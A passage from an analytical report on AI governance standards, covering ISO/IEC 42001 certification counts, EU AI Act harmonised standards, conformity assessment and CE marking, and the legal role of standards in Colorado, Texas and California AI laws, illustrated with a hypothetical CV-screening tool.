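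Certified organisations can also be compared with companies that use AI, which made up 20% of EU enterprises in 2025, according to EVS. The official figure covers businesses with at least ten employees. The EU has roughly 1.5 million of these, so about 300,000 use AI. Five hundred certified organisations, if all were European, would make up one in 600 of those AI users. Most of the 300,000 probably just use tools they have bought and have little reason to seek a certificate. The certified share must be higher among companies that sell AI.

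### What the counts leave out

The ISO Survey depends on certification bodies sending in their figures, and not all of them do so every year.

| Standard | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | 1,265,216 | 837,978 | 1,474,118 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 71,549 | 47,291 | 96,709 |

The 2022 figures come from ISO, and the others from GlobalSTD. The reported number of quality certificates worldwide fell by a third in 2023 and recovered a year later, which is far more likely to reflect a change in who reported than a real loss of certificates. China accounts for 44% of the ISO 9001 certificates in the 2024 survey, so gaps in one country's data can change the world total. The consultancy Mesopartner notes that important certification bodies from seven countries, including Japan, the UK and the US, were missing from the 2019 survey.

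GlobalSTD shows ISO/IEC 27001 growing by 104% between 2023 and 2024. Growth from 2022 to 2024 was 35%, which is probably a more accurate measure. The first official figures for ISO/IEC 42001 may have similar gaps, so a jump in the second year could partly reflect better reporting.

The accreditors also run a database, IAF CertSearch, where buyers can check individual certificates. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) reports that it held more than 2.5 million certifications by January 2025, after the IAF made uploading mandatory. Germany's accreditor, DAkkS, doesn't enforce that rule. Its notice *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that uploading certificate data voluntarily may be inadmissible under accreditation law. A German provider's valid certificate could therefore be missing from the database. IAF CertSearch's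 *Market Intelligence* says the ISO Survey also includes certification bodies that may not be in the database.

Both sources are meant to count only certificates from accredited bodies. One certificate can cover several offices, so the 3.28 million certificates in the 2025 survey cover 5.25 million sites.

### What surveys of use measure

Survey questions are usually about looser kinds of use than certification, and their wording greatly affects the results. A manager may be "aware of" the NIST framework after reading a headline. A company "influenced by" it may have borrowed one idea, and a company that calls itself "aligned with" it has usually made that judgement itself. NIST doesn't certify organisations against its framework, so surveys can't count NIST certificates.

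Suppose 1,000 companies answer a survey about ISO/IEC 42001, and 600 have heard of it, 300 say it influenced them, 100 consider themselves aligned with it and two have a certificate. A headline could accurately report 60% for awareness or 0.2% for certification.

In a 2024 UK government survey of 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, nearly half had no AI-specific security practices. The survey came before the British security code and EN 304 223, so it provides a baseline for measuring their effect but can't show whether anyone follows them.

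The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms sold AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists, and that together they contributed about £1 billion to the economy. A few hundred certificates worldwide could account for only a tiny part of that, so most of the money must come from other work, such as consultancy, testing and software. Much of that work may not follow any published standard.

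### Why so few organisations have a certificate

Cost may limit how widely the standards are used. Standards.ie's *UNE-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists the Spanish edition of the standard at €147.60 before tax. That price could deter a carers' organisation that wants to check what a provider has promised, but it would probably not deter a software company. The audit and the preparation cost far more. If the audit takes ten days at €1,500 a day, and an employee who costs €80,000 a year spends six months preparing for it, the total is €55,000, or €5,500 per customer for a provider with ten customers.

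Cost might reasonably deter a small provider from getting an AI certificate, but it doesn't explain why AI certificates are so much rarer than information security certificates. Those involve the same kinds of expense, and nearly 100,000 of them are in force.

A shortage of certifiers mattered at first. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023, according to AENOR, a Spanish company that certifies organisations and sells standards. The rules for its certifiers followed more than 18 months later, on 6 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). BSI announced its British accreditation in November 2025, two months before the date that CEPA gives, in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). BSI added an American accreditation in March 2026, and Bureau Veritas announced an Italian one in July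 in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

However, companies could get accredited certificates earlier from other bodies, as AWS did in November 2024. Certifiers are now promoting the certificate, which they would have little need to do if a shortage of auditors were still causing waiting lists. Consultants also offer to prepare a company for it in two weeks. The shortage probably explains much of the slow start but less of the low numbers in late 2026.

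Product tests and bias requirements are probably little used because the standards for them are unfinished, and nobody can comply with a text that is still changing. This explains less well the low use of ISO/IEC 42001, which has been complete for three years. Some European providers may have waited for EN 18286 instead. The European Commission had asked for a separate harmonised standard under the AI Act, although ISMS.online calls ISO/IEC 42001 "the leading candidate" for one. A provider that knew about the Commission's request had a good reason not to spend money on ISO/IEC 42001.

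The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems is also a limited explanation. It gives providers more time before they need the European standards, but it did little to reduce the legal value of ISO/IEC 42001, which never brought a presumption of conformity. If the law drives demand, interest in EN 18286 should rise as the new deadline approaches, and interest in ISO/IEC 42001 should rise much less.

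Weak demand from buyers seems the most convincing cause, though the evidence is indirect. The International Federation of Standards Users received 861 responses to a 2025 survey covering standards of all kinds. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* lists quality and safety as the main reasons for adopting standards, and regulation and suppliers' requirements as reasons for using them day to day. Regulation is mostly still to come for AI certificates, so their uptake depends largely on whether customers ask for them.

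KPMG Canada reports that 82% of Canadian business leaders had paused or slowed parts of their AI strategy over data security, privacy and risk. But instead of relying on a certificate, a buyer with these concerns can send the provider a questionnaire, run its own trial or not buy at all. Aventra claims that its certificate lets customers "entirely bypass" reviews that take months. If many buyers accepted this claim, Aventra's competitors would have rushed to get certified too. A hospital buying the CV tool would be unwise to skip its review, because the certificate doesn't cover the tool itself.

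Some early certificate holders sell advice on AI governance, which gives them a further reason to get certified. KPMG Canada says the process gave it first-hand experience that helps it support clients.

### How older standards spread

Companies are still interested in certification generally. ISO (2013) counted about 1.5 million certificates across seven management system standards at the end of 2012. The total in the 2025 survey, which covered more standards, was more than twice as high.

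ISO/IEC 27001 is the closest comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, because many of the same software companies buy it. ISO and IEC first published ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2005, and ISO's survey found about 5,800 certificates at the end of 2006. The count reached 44,486 in 2020, 15 years after publication, according to ISO (2021), and more than doubled in the next four years. ISO/IEC 42001 could not fairly be expected to match the 2020 count within three years.

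Even so, ISO/IEC 42001 has started more slowly than ISO/IEC 27001 did. If the unofficial estimates are roughly right, it had fewer than a tenth as many certificates after almost three years as ISO/IEC 27001 had after 14 months. This is partly because ISO/IEC 27001 grew out of a British standard, so some companies already had a suitable management system and only needed to convert their certificates.

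ISO 45001, on health and safety at work, had an even bigger advantage of this kind because it replaced an older standard, and companies had to switch before their old certificates lapsed. AI had no older standard to replace. ISO 45001 came out in March 2018, and IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) reports that its certificates increased by 392% in 2020.

Other management standards have stayed small for years. The table uses GlobalSTD's figures for the end of 2024.

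| Standard | Subject | First published | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 45001 | Health and safety at work | 2018 | 542,527 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 2005 | 96,709 |
| ISO 37001 | Preventing bribery | 2016 | 9,952 |
| ISO 39001 | Road traffic safety | 2012 | 1,880 |
| ISO 55001 | Managing physical assets | 2014 | 687 |
| ISO 44001 | Business partnerships | 2017 | 110 |

Five of the 16 standards in the 2024 survey had fewer than 1,000 certificates. The survey may have missed some certificates, but not enough to bring the count for asset management close to that for information security. A new standard can therefore stay rare for a decade, and its age alone is a poor predictor of how widely it will be adopted.

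Organizations in Italy and Peru hold more than half of the certificates for the bribery standard, although bribery is a problem in many other countries. National laws or purchasing rules probably created much of the demand. ISO/IEC 42001 might spread just as unevenly if a few governments or large buyers required it.

If the figure for ISO/IEC 42001 doubled every year from 400, it would pass the 2024 figure for ISO/IEC 27001 in about eight years. At 21% a year, the average growth rate for ISO/IEC 27001 between 2020 and 2024, it would take about 28 years.

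The European standards on bias and risk are not yet final, which is enough to explain why they are little used. ISO/IEC 42001 may be little used because it is new, but poor fit is also a serious possibility, since the certificate covers an organisation and buyers mostly want to know about a product. Renewals will help distinguish between these explanations. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024 should come up for renewal in late 2027. If early holders let their certificates lapse, the standard's newness will no longer be a good explanation for its low use.

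## Harmonised standards and CE marking in the European Union

From 2 December 2027, the CV tool's provider will have to show that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements before selling it to employers in the EU. Harmonised standards are supposed to make this easier, but by late October 2026 only one had the legal status needed to do so.

### Classifying the tool and choosing standards

The provider first checks whether the tool is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, are exempt unless they profile people. The CV tool evaluates applicants from their personal data, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. A provider outside the EU has the same duties and must also appoint a representative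 inside it.

The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, which correspond to these duties:

| Article | Duty | European standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Use suitable data and check it for bias | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 |
| 12 | Make the system keep logs | prEN 18229-1 |
| 13 | Give employers the information they need | prEN 18229-2 |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | prEN 18229-3 |
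| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18229-4, prEN 18229-5, prEN 18282 |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | EN 18286 |
| 43 | Assess conformity | prEN 18285 |

If a provider uses a method outside the harmonised standards, such as ISO/IEC TS 4213 for its accuracy tests, it has to explain in its technical documentation how that method meets the EU AI Act's requirements.

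### When a provider needs a notified body

Providers assess hiring tools through internal control, with no outside involvement, whether or not they apply harmonised standards. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the requirements for the tool, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

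The Act's recitals justify this by citing outside certifiers' limited experience with such systems, and call it suitable "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law.

Biometric systems are different. This category covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition, where the Act allows them.

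| System | Route before sale |
|---|---|
| CV tool | Internal control |
| Biometric system, with cited harmonised standards applied in full | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometric system, with standards missing or applied only in part | Notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The procedure in that product's own law |

Suppose a company sells museums an installation that reads visitors' expressions. The only cited standard mainly covers the company's management system, so the company couldn't use standards to show that the installation itself meets the requirements. If the duties already applied, it would need a notified body to examine its management system and documentation. The body could ask for further tests and would issue a certificate valid for up to four years. Once the other standards are cited, the company could apply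 them in full and assess the installation without a notified body. If the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, the company would need the notified body only for the restricted part.

Once the standards arrive, there will be fewer outside checks on the systems that legislators singled out for such checks. This is reasonable if the standards are precise enough for a company to check its own work reliably. If they let the company choose its own limits, the company would both set the criteria and judge whether it had met them.

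The AI Act bans emotion recognition systems in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the ban to job applicants too, so a provider generally could not add emotion recognition to a hiring tool.

The draft standard prEN 18285 is meant to explain how to carry out conformity assessments under the AI Act. In its 2023 request, the Commission asked for procedures that both providers and outside assessors could use, and for criteria for assessors' competence. The Act's instructions for internal control are only a few sentences long. A useful standard would specify details such as how many records to sample and whether the engineer who built a system may also check it. The standard can't change which systems need a notified body, because the Act determines that.

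### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Once the tool has passed, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. This identifies the tool, lists any harmonised standards used and states that the provider takes sole responsibility for the declaration. The provider has to keep it for ten years.

The provider then adds the CE marking. For software that employers use online, this can be a digital mark in the interface. The mark means that the provider has declared the tool compliant, but an authority may not have tested it. If a notified body was involved, its number appears beside the mark.

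Before the first sale, the provider also registers the tool in an EU database that the public can search. The entry includes the intended purpose, the countries where the tool is available, the declaration and the instructions for use. Since the instructions have to state the tool's accuracy, a rejected applicant could look it up. Public employers must register their use of the tool, so an applicant could see in the database that a public hospital uses it. Private employers don't have to register, so an applicant to a private clinic would depend on the clinic to disclose its use, which the Act requires it to do.

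### Checks after the sale

Because no outside body checks the tool before sale, enforcement depends largely on the national market surveillance authorities. They can demand the provider's documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the Act can complain to them. If an authority found that the tool rejected carers unlawfully, it could order the provider to correct the tool or withdraw it from the market. Authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people's rights.

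Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a provider with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €300,000.

Authorities can use these powers only if they have the staff to do so. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, acknowledges that the member states were late in setting up their governance and conformity assessment frameworks.

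### What citation in the Official Journal changes

The presumption of conformity begins only when a standard is cited in the Official Journal. According to the European Commission, the burden of proof then shifts to the authority, which must show that a provider following the standard does not conform.

Suppose a nurse complains that the CV tool penalised a career break. If the provider follows EN 18286, the authority must presume that the provider's management system meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, unless the authority can show otherwise. But the complaint is mostly about risk management and data, for which the Commission had cited no standard by late October 2026. The provider would have to show that it complies on those points without the benefit of a presumption.

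Sources give different publication dates for EN 18286, partly because they use "published" for different events. In *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Formal vote closes, according to CEN's catalogue entry |
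| 12 July | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 23 July | BSI announces the British edition |
| 30 July | CEN-CENELEC announce publication |
| 4 August | Publication date in the catalogue entry |
| 14 October | Presumption of conformity begins, after the Commission cites the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 |

BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the presumption of conformity in July, almost three months before it took effect. A provider that relied on the announcement would have had a good standard but no legal benefit from it.

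In other fields, the European Commission often relies on outside consultants to check a standard before citing it. For AI, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it uses its own staff. The reviewers use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. One criterion is that a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices". prEN 18228 might not meet this criterion, because it lets one provider accept a 3% risk and another only 1%. The Commission would have to decide whether a choice is still arbitrary if the provider has documented its reasons.

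A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard doesn't fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its citation.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the drafters began work while legislators were still changing the Act. The deadline was April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

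CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025, the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* replaced the original request with one based on the final law. CEN and CENELEC also missed the new deadline, which was August 2025 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Standards that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

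The main objection is that this gives most experts less influence. Working group members received the six drafts "for information and final comments" after the small group had made the main choices. If a standard skips the vote, national bodies also lose their last chance to reject it. CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and pointed out that the enquiry stayed open to all stakeholders. Speed also had some value for the public, since the alternatives were to enforce the law without standards or postpone it.

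In the end, the EU postponed it anyway. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
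| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament's position on the amending regulation is dated 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026), so the Parliament's research note must be wrong to give 29 May as the date of adoption. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the original deadline for hiring tools.

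The regulation also made substantive changes, for example by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A hospital could therefore check the CV tool's results on its own applicants instead of relying on the provider's test.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. But the drafters did lack time, and time may still be short. The risk management standard is due for publication on 30 March 2027. If citation takes as long as it did for EN 18286, about three months after adoption, providers will have roughly five months to apply the standard before the duties begin.

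The delay also gives providers a reason to launch early. Under the Act's transitional rules, most systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could avoid duties that apply to a competitor launched in January 2028, though regular updates might soon end the exemption.

### Common specifications as a fallback

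Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself if, for example, standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no cited standard covers the same requirements and none is expected within a reasonable time. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. They are harder to ignore than a voluntary standard, because a provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

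The missed deadlines meet the first condition, but the second is debatable while work on the drafts continues. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications because it valued the consensus and technical knowledge behind standards. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

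Guidance wouldn't bring a presumption of conformity, so a common specification limited to hiring tools would help more if there is still no cited standard on bias by late 2027. But the Commission would have to start drafting it well before then, and would need the experts who are already busy with the standards.

### General-purpose models and their code of practice

General-purpose models, such as the language model behind the newer version of the CV tool, fall under separate rules and don't need a CE marking. Their providers must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also take measures against systemic risks, such as loss of human control.

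The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026, and refers companies to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead. One likely reason is that a standard can take three years to develop, while the duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. The Act lets providers rely on a code until a harmonised standard is available.

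Companies that don't sign the code must show in another way that they comply. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a different voluntary code, which covers transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content.

The CV tool's provider still has to meet its own duties if it chooses a model whose developer signed the code. The developer's documentation might help with the technical file, but the provider has to test how the tool treats applicants.

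### Cost per system

The best-known cost estimates come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, written before the Act was final. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, it estimated that complying with the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or about 5% to 9% of the system's cost in total.

These figures leave out the quality management system, the largest expense for a new company. A supporting study by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, or €550,000 to €687,000 over five years. A provider with ten high-risk products would pay €55,000 to €69,000 per product, but one that sells only the CV tool would have to recover the whole amount from that tool.

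A company that already has a quality management system would pay much less. The estimates also predate all the European standards, whose level of detail will affect the actual cost. They still suggest that the Act's fixed costs will be hardest on small providers, which is a good reason to make the standards clear and cheap to obtain.

### Who writes the standards, and who may read them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards have legal effects and should therefore be drafted as openly as other EU rules. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public, and civil society better represented. In its view, a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting.

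The European Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which aims to widen participation, states that ongoing projects are confidential. A job applicant therefore can't find out whether the person who drafted a clause on bias works for a company that sells hiring software.

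This secrecy makes it hard to settle whether industry dominates the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and consultancies made up just over half of its members. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be right if some consultants described themselves as independent. A public list of members would allow outsiders to check.

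The Commission also argues that industry must play a central part, because companies have the technical expertise and will be the main users of the standards. Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but this money has to cover their work on all standards, not just those for AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

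In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing standards on toy safety. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies, and it had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

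By that reasoning, a carers' organisation should be able to get EN 18286 from the Commission without paying, now that the standard has been cited. The ruling was about requests for documents, so it doesn't by itself require standards bodies to put their catalogues online for free.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It says that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions aren't part of EU law, and that it must withhold them if their release would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest could also justify releasing such documents.

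The commercial argument for confidentiality is fairly strong for drafts, since a free draft might reduce sales of the finished standard, but it is weak for a list of members and their employers, which is no substitute for the standard. Confidentiality may help experts speak freely in meetings, but the committee could publish who attends without publishing who said what.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions. These are not binding, but the Commission has an opportunity to follow them because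 it proposed reforms to European standardisation in October. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the reforms as intended to speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation.

More openness would not settle whether standards bodies should deal with questions of rights. ANEC and BEUC want EU laws to be substantive enough that standards bodies have little discretion in interpreting them, and want each proposal checked to make sure it doesn't delegate lawmaking. The Commission relies on its own review and on the right of Parliament and member states to object. But a reviewer can only compare a standard with the Act, which doesn't specify how many qualified carers a hiring tool may wrongly reject. Legislators who want a particular limit will have to put it in the law.

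## Standards as a legal defence and a buying condition in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and a provider doesn't need federal approval to sell a CV tool. Standards matter mostly when a company has to defend itself in court or when a government decides what to buy. Medical devices are the main exception, because federal reviewers check most AI devices before sale.

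### The two protections in Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado was the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required providers and deployers of hiring tools to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful differences in treatment and results. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. The act gave companies two forms of protection.

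One was a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court assumes something is true until the other side proves otherwise. Suppose a Denver hospital uses the CV tool, and the attorney general sues because the tool rejects women who took career breaks. If the hospital had done its annual impact assessment, notified applicants and met its other duties under the act, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could still win by showing, for example, that managers had ignored recruiters' warnings.

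The other protection was an affirmative defence, which lets a company avoid liability for a violation if it can prove certain facts. The company had to discover and cure the violation through testing, an internal review or feedback it had encouraged. It also had to comply with both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognised framework at least as strict as the act.

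| | Rebuttable presumption | Affirmative defence |
|---|---|---|
| What the company had to show | It had carried out its duties under the act | It had found and cured the violation, and otherwise followed a recognised framework |
| What the attorney general could still prove | The company didn't take reasonable care | One of those conditions wasn't met |
| Role of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Benchmarks for the deployer's risk management programme | One way to meet the framework condition |

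A certificate would have helped a company prove that it followed ISO/IEC 42001. Compliance with NIST's framework would have been harder to prove, since NIST issues no certificates for it. Neither protection applied to private lawsuits, so a rejected nurse could still have sued the hospital under discrimination law.

### The repeal and the duties that start in 2027

No company was ever able to use these protections. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). In April, the AI company xAI sued to block it, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a law to repeal and replace it. When Polis signed the original act, he called it a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

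The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and both protections. It doesn't mention NIST or ISO. From 1 January 2027, the main duties for the CV tool will be:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Provider | Tell employers about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and explain how to monitor it |
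| Provider | Notify employers of updates likely to affect its results |
| Employer | Tell applicants that it uses the tool |
| Employer | Within 30 days of a rejection that the tool influenced, explain the tool's role |
| Employer | On request, let the applicant correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision |

The law covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. A recommendation that a recruiter weighs equally with their own opinion would probably count, though New York City's audit law does not cover it. Hospitals are exempt for most decisions about patients but not for hiring. A nurse who is turned down for a job can also ask which version of the tool the hospital used, and could then check whether a test or product certificate applied to that version.

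If the attorney general believes a company can cure a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so. This right expires in 2030 and doesn't protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. Unlike the old defence, it doesn't require the company to follow a standard or to find the problem itself.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that companies may still adopt the measures the legislature removed. In discrimination cases, courts will divide liability between provider and employer according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. If a court awards a nurse $100,000 and finds the provider 60% at fault, the provider owes $60,000. Records of careful testing could reduce the provider's share.

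This seems plausible, but the incentive is weaker than the one created by a defence written into law, because a company can't know in advance how much weight a court will give its certificate. The results of the 400-CV career-break test would probably help the company more, since they concern the tool itself.

Enforcement may also start late. In xAI's case, a federal court barred the attorney general from pursuing violations of the 2024 act or its replacement that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. If the court hasn't ruled by January, employers will have duties that the state can't yet enforce.

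### Texas's narrower defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, includes a legal defence. A company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only a company relying on an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to its risk framework, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

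In Texas, a company that finds the problem through testing therefore doesn't need to follow any framework to use the defence. The defence doesn't expressly require the company to cure the violation, though a separate provision gives it 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue. Texas also presumes that companies took reasonable care, and they don't have to do anything to earn the presumption.

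The defence matters less for hiring tools because the act prohibits so little. It bans AI that someone develops or deploys "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and unequal results alone don't prove intent. If the CV tool rejects carers because of a flaw in its training data, the provider probably hasn't violated the act and doesn't need the defence. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes the intent requirement and safe harbours as part of a more "innovation-friendly" balance.

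Job applicants may also struggle to complain. The act provides an online complaint form for consumers, but its definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. Texas cities can't pass an audit law like New York City's, because the act overrides local rules on AI.

### Frontier models and California's auditors

California and New York mention standards in their laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

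These laws make developers explain how they use standards, but following a standard doesn't give them a legal defence. A developer could adopt very little from any standard and still comply by explaining its approach. But if it promises to follow a particular standard and then doesn't, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The laws wouldn't normally cover the provider of a CV tool built on someone else's model.

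California has also begun to regulate the people and organisations that audit AI. In September 2026 it passed one law that sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing.

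A California register of auditors would be a serious burden if auditors accredited elsewhere had to qualify again, or if the state wrote its own tests. But many of the problems with New York City's audits came from auditors who made up data or whose independence was doubtful, and a register would let California exclude such auditors. The state could reduce the burden by accepting auditors who already meet international requirements such as ISO/IEC 42006.

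### Federal action against state laws

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but give AI companies a federal duty of care. The Senate draft would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, a major change because the United States has no general requirement for approval before sale.

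A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since President Trump can't repeal them by himself. The order also sought to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considers burdensome. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had already told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law ends up barring states from enforcing AI rules, in a signing statement filed with the Texas act in June 2025.

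The campaign has had mixed results. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it. In August, the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The court refused to suspend the ban, largely because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. That reasoning doesn't indicate how courts will treat other state laws.

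The uncertainty matters for standards because a legal defence is worth only as much as the liability it protects against. A company that bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025 to prepare for Colorado's act lost the legal benefit before it could use it. If Congress overrode the Texas act, the defence there would become worthless too.

### Whether a defence improves practice

The case for a legal defence is that companies will prevent more harm if prevention also protects them in court. Byte Back (2024), a law blog, wrote that the original structure of Colorado's law was meant to encourage companies to reduce risks early. Because the defence required companies to cure violations, it also gave them a reason to look for violations they might otherwise prefer not to know about.

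If a hospital has a 2% chance each year of facing $2 million in penalties, its expected cost is $40,000 a year, so a defence that works three times out of four is worth $30,000 a year. A thorough risk programme that costs $60,000 to set up would then pay for itself in two years, ignoring running costs.

The opposing argument is that legal defences reward paperwork. If a hospital spends $10,000 on policies that nobody follows, and they persuade the court half the time, they provide legal protection worth $20,000 a year. The thorough programme would cost another $50,000 and add $10,000 a year in protection. It might also prevent violations, but the defence gives the hospital little reason to choose it unless courts can tell the two apart.

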